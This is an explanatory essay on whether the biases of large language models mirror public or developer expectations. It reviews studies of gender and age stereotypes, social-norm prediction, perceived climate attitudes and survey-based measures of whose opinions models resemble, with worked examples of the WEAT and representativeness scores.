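# Do AI models' biases mirror what their developers and the public expect?

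## What the claim says and whose expectations it could mean

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. These models' answers often lean one way. For example, a model that writes a story about an unnamed nurse will usually make the nurse a woman, and a model that has to pick a side on a disputed question may pick the same side repeatedly. Researchers call such a lean a bias, which here means a systematic tilt in a model's answers towards or against a group, an opinion or an option, relative to a stated reference point.

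A common explanation is that models repeat what society already assumes because they learn from text written by people who hold stereotypes. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) make a strong version of this claim in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, writing that the behaviour they measured "reflects the Collective Intelligence of Western society", at least as the training data encode it. The general claim is that a model's bias expresses the same assumptions as collective expectation, the ideas that members of a society share about what people are like, think or ought to do.

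The claim can mean several things because "collective expectation" is a loose phrase. It can refer to what most people believe, what people suppose everyone else believes, or how a company wants its product to answer. Some writers use it almost as a synonym for the facts.

"Bias" also has more than one meaning. In its value-free sense, it means a predisposition toward certain answers before the evidence comes in. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines this precisely by comparing the distribution of answers a system would give while ignoring its input with the distribution it gives when it uses the input. The less the two differ, the more biased the system is. Such a bias can be harmless. In its critical sense, the word means an unfair tilt. Resnik again uses nurses as the example. Nurses are statistically likely to wear a dress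 to a formal occasion, but a party guest who was quicker to take the woman in a dress for a nurse than the man in a suit would be behaving badly. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, object that bias is always relative to something the word leaves unstated, and they cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition. The discussion below uses the value-free sense, which leaves open whether a given tilt is wrong.

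### Five things a bias could match

There are four standards against which one can hold a model's tilt, and a fifth possibility is that it fits none of them.

| Reference point | What it is | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The real state of affairs, such as the share of women among nurses | Official statistics |
| The majority view | What most members of a named population privately believe | A representative survey |
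| The perceived majority | What people believe most others think | A survey that asks people to guess others' answers |
| The makers' views | What a model's developers and raters think or want | Written principles, ratings, surveys of the raters |
| None of these | A tilt that no group holds and no statistic supports | A mismatch with all four |

Raters are people companies pay to compare or score a model's answers. They may disagree with the developers, so the fourth row may split in two.

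Jobs are useful for seeing how these standards differ, because governments count who does them. Kotek and her co-authors gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. English grammar allows either answer. They used 15 sentence patterns, each in four versions with the jobs and pronouns swapped, and gave every model all 60 sentences three times. On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When a first name made the answer clear ("Mary, the doctor"), they got it right at least 97% of the time, so they were using the stereotype in place of missing information and could override it when the sentence supplied that information.

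The authors then compared these choices with US employment figures and with older ratings by English speakers of how male or female each job seems. The choices fitted the ratings better than the employment figures, but they were more extreme than both, so the models had exaggerated the belief they resembled. Someone who rates "nurse" as a female job may be giving a personal belief or reporting how people in general see nurses, and we can't tell which from the rating. Stereotype ratings therefore fall somewhere between the majority view and the perceived majority.

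Later models behave differently. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compared ten models' stories about workers in 106 occupations with the same two kinds of benchmark, and the stories contained fewer men than either the labour statistics or the stereotype ratings would predict. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in five. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) also examined race. Across 41 occupations, models generated too many women, Hispanic and Asian workers compared with US job statistics, and too few White and Black workers. Men were most over-represented as truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, so the old association between men and manual labour remained, although the rest of the pattern looks new.

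The answer can also differ between models from one company. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) measured how far five models' answers were from human perceptions of jobs, US labour statistics and a 50–50 split. Of the OpenAI models, GPT-4o came closest to human perception, while GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o mini were furthest from it. The 50–50 split is a standard of neutrality that nobody has to believe or expect, and a model that matched it would most likely be following its developers' aims.

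### What people believe and what they think others believe

On some subjects, the majority view differs from what people think the majority view is. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, use a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries, conducted as part of the 2021/22 Gallup World Poll. In that survey, 69% of respondents said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Respondents guessed, on average, that 43 out of 100 others in their country would say the same.

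So a clear majority was willing, but the typical respondent believed only a minority was. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries, by about 44 percentage points in Guinea but under 13 in France.

Suppose now that a model, writing about ordinary citizens, keeps portraying them as unwilling to pay for climate policy. Is that society's expectation? In one sense it plainly is, because it is what people expect of each other. But it contradicts what most of them privately say they would do. Anyone who calls the model's tilt "the majority view" has made a mistake that no amount of further data about the model will reveal, since the mistake is about the people. (Some models can estimate the guessed figure itself with fair accuracy, which the next section takes up.)

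### How a model is made, and who has a say

Four layers stand between society and an answer on a screen, and different people control each.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large collection of text and the model learns to predict it. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026) explain in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* that this text is full of people making sense of situations through roles, norms and identities, so a model that predicts it well has to learn those regularities along with the grammar. The model is therefore influenced by millions of writers, most of whom had no idea they were contributing, and by the few engineers who decide what text to collect and what to discard. For example, Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how a filter meant to remove harmful content from C4, a large web collection, in effect removed African-American English and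 text about LGBTQ people. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training turns it into one by training the model further on example answers and on raters' choices among several answers. People can't judge every answer, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to imitate the raters' preferences and score answers in their place. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of continuations, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it. All five favored the stereotype on gender. On religion all five favored the contradiction, as did four of them on race. For most of the five, the average over all topics was near zero, so they would look neutral to anyone who saw only that figure. If these reward models are typical, the people behind the preference data push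 against some stereotypes and leave others in place.

Developers also write down what they want. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of their intended character and values. Askell and Carlsmith write in it that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Askell wrote most of the document, and dozens of colleagues and outside readers commented on it. Anthropic conceded when announcing it that outputs might not always follow it, so a company's stated wishes are weak evidence of what its model does.

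The third layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the business running a product places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The last layer is the user's prompt. When the two conflict, the model's developer determines which takes priority. OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level and trains its models to prioritize higher levels, with its own rules ranking above those of users and of businesses that build on its models. A bias that appears in one chatbot may therefore be absent from another that runs on the same model.

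### The public and the training population

A survey of the public counts each person once, whereas the training population is made up of the people whose writing, ratings and instructions shaped a model, weighted by how much each contributed. Someone who has posted on forums daily for twenty years counts far more than someone who reads but never writes, and a person without internet access hardly counts at all.

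Stanford HAI's policy brief *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) divides the people who contribute to a language model into internet users, crowd workers (OpenAI had used some in Kenya) and developers. It also lists groups of Americans whose views the models of that time reflected poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and regular worshippers. These groups make up a large part of the American public but probably produce a smaller share of web text and rating work, though the brief's survey comparison alone cannot show that this is the cause. Powdthavee and Geiger found a similar pattern between countries, with larger errors where fewer people are online and incomes are lower. They attribute this to what the training data represent.

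How much each group's expectations count also shifts during training. Resnik argues that human feedback replaces one poorly understood set of biases, drawn from the language of an enormous number of people, with another that comes from far fewer. By his own account the replacement is incomplete, since developers deliberately keep the model close to what it learned in pre-training. No one has measured how much each group contributes to the resulting mixture. A few pages of written principles may outweigh a million web pages on one subject and have almost no effect on another.

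### A weak claim and a strong one

"AI bias reflects society" can mean two different things. The weak claim is that biases come from people, through their writing, ratings or instructions. The strong claim is that the bias is the majority view of some population, either the public or the people who supplied the training data.

The weak claim is hard to refute because nearly everything that goes into a model comes from people. It would be doubtful if two copies of a model, trained on identical material from different random starting values, developed opposite biases, or if a model favoured whichever option came first in a list, regardless of what the options were. But a claim this broad doesn't identify which people are responsible.

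The source of a bias can be hard to find, as one recent experiment shows. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. They had the base model and three successive post-trained versions write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman rose at every stage, to 2.31, then 2.77, then 3.14 times those of the base model. Compared with 2025 US job statistics, women were already overrepresented in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap widened. Counting gendered words in the text used for the first post-training stage did not reveal the cause. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. The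 weak claim can still be right, since the cause may lie in associations from pre-training that later training brought out.

The same result also complicates the strong claim. Throughout training, the model ranked jobs conventionally, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters the least likely. Someone who checked only this ranking would conclude that the model had absorbed society's stereotypes, while the overall share of women would suggest that it had overturned them. A claim that a bias "matches" a population therefore has to specify whether it means the direction of the bias, its size or the ranking.

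A representative survey of the named population would refute the strong claim for a particular bias if it found that most people hold the opposite view. The claim would fail more mildly if the population split 55 to 45 and the model gave the majority's answer every time, because the bias would be in the right direction but the model's answers wouldn't reflect the disagreement.

Agreement, however, is weak evidence of whose expectations a model follows, because different groups may expect the same answers. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of sensitive prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to the company's written principles. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Participants had to read English, a third of them lived in the United States, and the ranking model had learned from human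 preferences, so the figure may somewhat overstate how well the principles match public views. Even if it is accurate, a model that followed its developer would give much the same answers to most of those prompts as one that followed the people surveyed. Only questions on which the reference points disagree can show which one a model follows, and a later section describes a test that uses such questions. In OpenAI's data, the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company changed its principles on some points but not others.

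## How training text teaches a model what people expect

A language model learns that most nurses are women without explicit instruction, by predicting the next word in text during pre-training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The less probability it gave the word that actually followed, the larger its penalty. It then adjusts its internal numbers so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text.

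Suppose "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" in 90 passages out of 100 and by "he" in the other 10 (these numbers are invented). The standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. A model that gives each pronoun 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. One that gives "she" 99% averages 0.47, because it receives a large penalty whenever the right word is "he". The average is lowest, at 0.33, when the model gives "she" exactly 90%. Pre-training therefore penalises both neutrality and exaggeration, and pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, whatever they are. The model's output can still exaggerate those proportions after pre-training. If the system always chose the most likely word, it would write "she" 100 times out of 100.

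Most sentences occur only once, so a table of counts would be little help with new ones, and the model has to generalise. Resnik explains that it does this by compressing what it learns, which gives words with similar surroundings similar internal representations even if they never appear together. In his example, few texts mention both the novel *Les Misérables* and the ancient battle of Thermopylae, but texts about either tend to contain the word "outnumbered", which is enough to connect them. Longer chains of shared words can form connections in the same way.

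A model can therefore link a group of people to a trait even if no writer mentioned the two in the same sentence. Counting gendered words in a model's training examples misses these indirect links. This may be why Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak could not use such counts to explain OLMo 3's growing preference for female characters.

### The association test

Before chat assistants existed, researchers measured these associations in word embeddings, an older and simpler way of learning from text. A word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear around it. Current models compute a new representation each time a word occurs, so the test below is now mostly of historical interest, but it was the first clear evidence that ordinary text is enough to produce human-like bias.

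In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) modelled their test on psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed, and the difference in speed measures the association. The researchers replaced speed with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

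Their Word Embedding Association Test needs two lists of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant). Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the pleasant list. The effect size then compares the two groups of targets:

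effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

Here is a small example with invented similarities.

| Word | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| daisy | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| flea | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The flowers average 0.07 and the insects −0.03, a difference of 0.10. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.07, so the effect size is about 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The effect size only compares the two groups with each other. If every score rose by 0.05, it would stay the same, although the insects would now lean towards the pleasant words. So a large effect for young and old people's names, for example, doesn't establish that the text is hostile to old people.

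The researchers applied the test to GloVe, a set of word embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from earlier psychological studies. Flower names lay closer to pleasant words than insect names did (effect size 1.50), as did European American names compared with African American names (1.41). Men's names lay closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81). Psychologists had found all three associations in people, but the effect sizes aren't comparable. The human test measures variation between people, while this one measures variation between words, because an embedding combines the text of all its writers.

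The same vectors also contained facts. Across 50 occupations, those whose names were closer to female words tended to have a higher percentage of women in US statistics (a correlation of 0.90). The program had learned a harmless preference for flowers, a racial prejudice and a fairly accurate picture of the labour market from the text, all by the same method.

The pattern also appears outside the web. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) found gender stereotypes consistently across more than 65 million words of children's and adults' conversations, books, films and television.

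### Quick associations and considered opinions

Psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people state when asked, from implicit ones, which researchers infer from measures such as how quickly people sort words. The two can differ. A man may sincerely say that women are as suited to science as men, yet be slower to pair "physics" with women's names than with men's. Opinion surveys collect explicit attitudes, so if text mainly reflects implicit ones, a model's bias could come directly from society and still differ from the majority view in those surveys.

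Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, tested whether text reflects people's implicit or explicit attitudes. They compared the attitudes of about 100,000 English speakers in the United States towards 55 topics, such as rich and poor or dogs and cats, with word embeddings for the same topics. Associations in contemporary English were strongly related to the implicit attitudes but not to the explicit ones. The link to implicit attitudes also appeared in 200 years of English books and in most of 53 other languages. This suggests that the text carries something older and more widespread than the participants' opinions.

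Other work suggests a weaker match. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) report a correlation of only 0.26 between the attitudes the association test predicts and those people display in existing implicit tests. *Echoes of Culture* compared averages for broad topics, and averages often correlate better than individual cases, so the two findings may be compatible. Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. According to *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019), it mixes explicit and implicit bias and measures neither properly, because people's stated beliefs also influence what they write.

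One way around that problem is to study words that people rate as neutral but that mostly appear with positive or negative words. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* did this with words such as "cause", which people use far more often when writing about harm than about joy. If such a word still triggers a positive or negative reaction in an implicit test, the reaction can't come from a belief about the word, and the words it usually appears with are the likelier source. The paper concludes that implicit bias does reflect which words appear together.

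Bryson, one of the inventors of the association test, drew a similar distinction in Princeton Alumni Weekly. She said that parts of the brain may absorb biases directly from language, while other parts consciously choose which to accept. Surveys record the outcome of that choice, but embeddings and base models have no such second step.

### Where text departs from the facts

The 0.90 correlation with job statistics could suggest that text mostly describes the world as it is, and that a model's "stereotypes" are therefore just information. Testing this requires a subject on which expectation and fact disagree, and *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses age. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age, and over the past decade the share of women in an occupation has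 not correlated with its workers' median age.

Researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites, and found that women appeared younger than men throughout. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they checked, yet men appeared older than women in Google Images. Some of these gaps reflect real age differences, since the actresses on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger than the actors on average. Film and fame select for young women, and a great deal of what appears online is about film and famous people.

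Text showed a similar pattern. GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI language model, is a base model, so no human ratings or written principles had influenced it. Across 3,495 social categories, from "intern" to "chairman of the board", the more strongly it associated a category with men, the more strongly it associated that category with old age (correlation 0.87). Eight other language models gave similar results. GPT-2's associations also predicted some of the real age differences between occupations, so the text it learned from was partly accurate and partly distorted.

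People share this expectation. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants in the control group searched for unrelated pictures, such as apples and guitars, and then guessed the average age of people in various jobs. When they thought a job was mostly done by women, they guessed that its workers were 2.15 years younger. Their beliefs match the text but not the census, which is consistent with the text having recorded what people expect.

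The researchers then had ChatGPT, using the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. The prompts gave no ages, but the model made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When the same model scored the résumés, older applicants did better, and age helped men more than women. Young women scored higher than young men, however, so the bias did not always work against women.

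These gaps are modest, and the study doesn't trace them to particular text. ChatGPT also went through post-training, which could have widened or narrowed them. But GPT-2 learned its associations only from text, and they are in the same direction.

### Predicting what strangers find appropriate

Unlike an embedding, which can only associate words, a modern model can also answer direct questions about what people expect, and it does so very well when the questions are about everyday manners.

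Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 places to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing in a lift. The US participants, who also numbered 555, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the human averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's.

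Three later models did nearly as well. The table gives their results when they could answer with decimals.

| Model | R² | Average error (0–9 scale) | Participants further from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison with people makes the models look better than it should, because the models estimated an average while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who knows that most people mind whistling on a bus, but doesn't mind it herself, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness largely reflects a shared standard and only partly a personal preference. That is plausible for belching in church and less so for reading on a pavement. People asked to guess the average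 would probably come closer to it, and Strimling and colleagues suggest that experiment. The R² of 0.89 doesn't depend on the comparison with individuals, so it is the sounder result.

The ratings that the models predicted measure a dominant social expectation, in this case a shared standard of how people ought to behave, rather than a pure majority view or a pure perceived majority. The expectation is American, because the participants came from an American online panel, which the researchers balanced by gender, age, politics and education. They doubt that the models would do equally well for distant cultures.

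When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others also tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. All four thought kissing at the cinema more acceptable than people did, by 1.5 to 3 points. The paper suggests this may be because films and books often show romance in cinemas but seldom show the people sitting behind the couple. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema too harshly, perhaps because "mumble" is usually a criticism, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of them rated reading in church too low, where people may well have been thinking of hymns and scripture.

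Errors like these are evidence about where the models' expectations came from. If the explanations are right, the models learned how writing portrays a situation, and did worst where that portrayal differs from what people in the situation would think. This doesn't explain every error. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, while the other three models came within about a point.

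Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from text is enough to produce this skill. That goes a little further than their evidence, since all four models had also been through post-training, which relies heavily on people's judgements about suitable answers. Testing base models would show how much of the skill comes from the text alone.

### Predicting what people think of each other

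People mostly know what others think about manners, but they misjudge opinion on climate policy. The worldwide survey described earlier found that people greatly underestimate how many others would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. A model has to reproduce this mistake to estimate what people think the majority believes, which makes climate policy a harder case than manners.

Powdthavee and Geiger gave four models this task for 125 countries. One version of the prompt contained only the country's name. Another also stated how many people there had said they would contribute themselves, and others added details such as average age, income and temperature. The table shows each model's average error in percentage points for two versions, and the gap between real and perceived willingness that its estimates implied when the prompt included all of this information.

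| Model | Error with country name only | Error with name and real willingness | Implied gap with all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

The real gap was 28.7 points with every country weighted equally. Claude and Llama had the smallest errors, 5.4 points, when they received people's real willingness as input, so much of the success depended on survey data that the researchers supplied. A simple regression on the same kind of country data did about as well as Claude, although it first had to be fitted to the right answers for most of the countries, which Claude did not need. Given only a name, three of the models still did respectably, with errors of 7.6 to 9 points.

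Giving GPT-4o mini and Gemini the true figure made their estimates of the perceived majority view worse. The estimates followed that figure too closely and ended up roughly halfway between what people would do and what people believed others would do. A researcher who relied on such a model to learn what a society expects would conclude that people understand each other better than they do.

All four models did worse for poorer and less connected countries. The relationship is moderate, with income accounting for 11% to 27% of the differences in error, depending on the model.

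The models might also have memorized the survey, which was published before the training data of three of them ended. Powdthavee and Geiger think this unlikely. When they swapped country names and left the other data alone, accuracy barely changed, but false willingness figures made three of the four models clearly less accurate. These tests show how the models used a full prompt, but they can't rule out memorization when the prompt contained only a country name. All four models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so we can't infer much from their errors about what the best current models could do.

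### Is harmful bias built in?

If text carries people's expectations and training teaches a model to reproduce text, the model will also reproduce some unfair expectations. Resnik makes the stronger claim that harmful bias follows from the design of language models and that nobody can remove it without changing that design.

His argument starts from the training goal. Developers want the model's probabilities to match those of human writing, and a good match requires the model to capture what shapes that writing, including prejudice as well as grammar. But word frequencies don't reveal why words go together. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means. Nurses also happen to wear blue often at work, and anyone may use that as a clue. A dress at a formal party, as in his example of the two guests, is an equally true clue but an unfair one. In the training text, all of these are words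 that occur together, so a model that learns only from prediction has no basis for using the uniform and ignoring the dress.

He thinks later training can't fully fix this because the undesirable associations are closely linked to the useful ones. He compares the process to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. Developers keep the model close to what it learned in pre-training because pushing it too hard towards the raters' preferences might make it produce gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

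The weak step in Resnik's argument is from "frequency carries no label" to "the model cannot tell the difference". People also write about unfairness, in complaints about the guest who took a woman doctor for a nurse, in etiquette guides and in employment law. A model that predicts all this text well has to learn which inferences people resent, and the accuracy that Strimling and colleagues measured suggests that models do learn a good deal about disapproval. Resnik anticipates this reply. He says a model may describe the difference correctly and still have the bias in its internal representations, so asking it questions proves nothing. The warning is fair, and a later section describes cases that support it. But it also makes his claim hard to refute, because he accepts no evidence from a model's direct answers, and he concedes that he has no proof of his own.

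Resnik's argument also gives no way to predict which way a bias will lean. If models only reproduced the text's associations, we would expect their stories to contain too many men in most jobs. Recent models put women in too many jobs instead. Resnik can say that post-training replaced one bias with another, as he expects it to, but then the models' design explains only why there is some bias, and the content of that bias depends on other people's choices.

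Finally, he lists assumptions that may not hold in future, namely that developers train one general-purpose model on a huge, mostly unselected body of text, and on text alone. Many current models also learn from images, but that alone is unlikely to help, because Guilbeault and colleagues found the same age distortion in pictures as in words. Careful selection of the training material would challenge his conclusion more seriously.

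His case is strong for base models, which are trained only to match human text. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan made much the same claim when they put "necessarily" in the title of their 2016 draft. The published version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, dropped the word. The weaker title is safer for assistants, because whether an association leads to a harmful answer depends on later training.

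### Predicting an expectation and acting on it

For a base model, predicting and acting are the same thing, so if it has learned that stories about nurses usually continue with "she", it continues them with "she". An assistant's own answers can differ from what it predicts people would say. For example, it might estimate that Americans would give crying on a bus a low rating, but still answer with a kind yes when asked whether it is all right to cry there.

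People can also know a stereotype, or even react to it quickly, without following it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants' implicit bias did not predict how cooperatively they behaved towards others.

The studies of manners and climate attitudes measured what models can report about expectations, because their prompts asked for other people's answers. Powdthavee and Geiger's prompt reminded the model that it was estimating beliefs about willingness, not willingness itself. A model could do such a task accurately whether it shares, rejects or ignores the expectation. The résumé study measured behavior, because the model was writing about an applicant and had not been asked what people assume about women's ages.

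GPT-4o mini, which was tested in both kinds of study, was one of the two weaker models at estimating what people believe about their neighbours' willingness to pay for climate action. Yet when it wrote résumés, it made women younger than men, as the American participants did in their guesses. Because the topics differ, this only hints that a model can follow one expectation unprompted and be poor at describing another when asked.

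## Whose survey answers a model's answers resemble

In the studies of manners and climate attitudes, researchers asked models what other people think. To find out which views appear in a model's own answers, researchers give it an opinion survey without mentioning anyone else's opinion, then look for the people whose answers are most similar to the model's.

### Putting a survey to a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed a widely used method in the paper behind the Stanford HAI brief discussed earlier. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey of US adults. Each question listed its options by letter, for example from "A. A great deal" to "D. Not at all".

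The researchers took the probability that the model gave each answer letter as its next word, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. If the model gave "A" a probability of 30%, "B" 10% and the other answer letters none, its answer would count as 75% A and 25% B. The researchers compared this spread of answers with the spread among all respondents, and with the spreads in 60 groups such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

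Other researchers ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. Both methods record a choice from a fixed list, which is not how most people use a chatbot. A later section discusses doubts about whether such choices measure an opinion at all.

### The representativeness score

To compare two spreads, Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Picture each spread as a row of sandpiles, one for each option. The distance is the least work it takes to turn one row into the other, where moving all the sand by one option counts as 1. The representativeness score turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

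score = average over all questions of [1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A score of 1 means the two spreads are identical.

Suppose that 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, while the model always says yes. To match the people's answers, 40% of the model's answers would have to move one step, from yes to no, so the distance is 0.4. With two possible answers, N − 1 is 1, and the score is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. The model loses 0.4 even though it always gives the majority's answer, because it never gives the minority's.

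On a yes/no question that splits people 60–40, a model that tossed a coin would score 0.9, because only 10% of its answers would have to change to match the population's. Tossing a coin scores higher than always giving the majority answer unless the majority is larger than three-quarters. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce a population along with its disagreements, but it makes a low score ambiguous. The model may favor the minority's answer, or it may give the majority's answer too consistently.

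The score also depends on the order of the options. If everybody answered "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always said "a fair amount" would score 0.67 and one that always said "not at all" would score 0.

### What the early models looked like

The models in the 2023 paper are long obsolete, but its results shaped much of the later debate. The table compares two of OpenAI's models with some of the American groups.

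| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Among the ideological groups the base model came closest to moderates, and among the income groups to the poorest. The post-trained model came closest to liberals and did better with high earners than with low earners. People often summarise this as a move towards liberals, which is only half right. The score for liberals fell too, from 0.774 to 0.721. The newer model matched every group in the table worse than the older one did, and liberals simply lost the least. (How far post-training causes such shifts is the subject of a later section.)

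The main reason for the drop was a lack of variation in the model's answers. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, like the model in the example that always says yes. Its approval of President Biden was over 99%, while Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) notes that public polls were much more mixed. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's spread of answers with its most common answer, the model fit liberals and moderates well. They describe the result as close to a caricature of the groups it resembled.

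None of the nine models represented Americans well. All 60 groups gave answers closer to the general public's than any model did, and most models' answers were about as close to the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change are to each other. The political lean of the models' answers also varied by subject, and even text-davinci-003's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

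A perfect score is not necessarily desirable, because a model that matched public opinion exactly would also reproduce the public's prejudices. The paper therefore advises developers not to treat the score as a target.

### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) made a much more recent comparison in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using the European Social Survey, which collected answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They chose it partly because models have probably memorised a good deal of the better-known World Values Survey. Its 47 questions on values and opinions cover trust, climate change, gender equality, gay rights and European unification. In 21 of them, respondents rate how similar they are to an imaginary person, such as someone who wants to be rich.

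The researchers put every question to each model 20 times, in English and without a system prompt, and kept the most frequent answer. They then compared that answer with each respondent's:

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of possible answers

If a person answers 2 on a five-point question and the model's answer is 4, the answers are two steps apart, so the alignment is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaging over the questions gives a score for each person, and averaging those scores gives a score for a group or the whole sample.

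| Model | Overall alignment | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.746 | 20.8% |
| Mistral Large | 0.717 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.705 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.695 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.634 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.632 | 1.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 0.614 | 11.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 0.610 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.609 | 12.2% |
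| GPT-5.5 | 0.607 | 4.6% |

Refusals complicate the ranking, because a model that declines the most divisive questions gets its score from easier ones. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores without eight questions that at least one model had refused all 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 still ranked first, with 0.745, and GPT-5.5 fell to 0.581. Refusals were also a problem when researchers for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes, because Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

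### Why the middle answer scores well

The formula behind the table averages the distance between a model's one fixed answer and the answers of many people. That average is always smallest for the median answer, which is the answer of the person in the middle when everyone is lined up in order of their answers. The table therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models share Europeans' values more than OpenAI's models do.

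The score can be higher for an answer that few people give. In an invented example, 45% of people choose 1 on a five-point question, 10% choose 3 and 45% choose 5. A model that answers 3 matches only 10% of people but is two steps from everyone else, so its average distance is 1.8 and its score is 0.64. A model that answers 1 matches 45% of people but is two steps from 10% and four steps from the other 45%, so its average distance is 2 and its score is 0.60.

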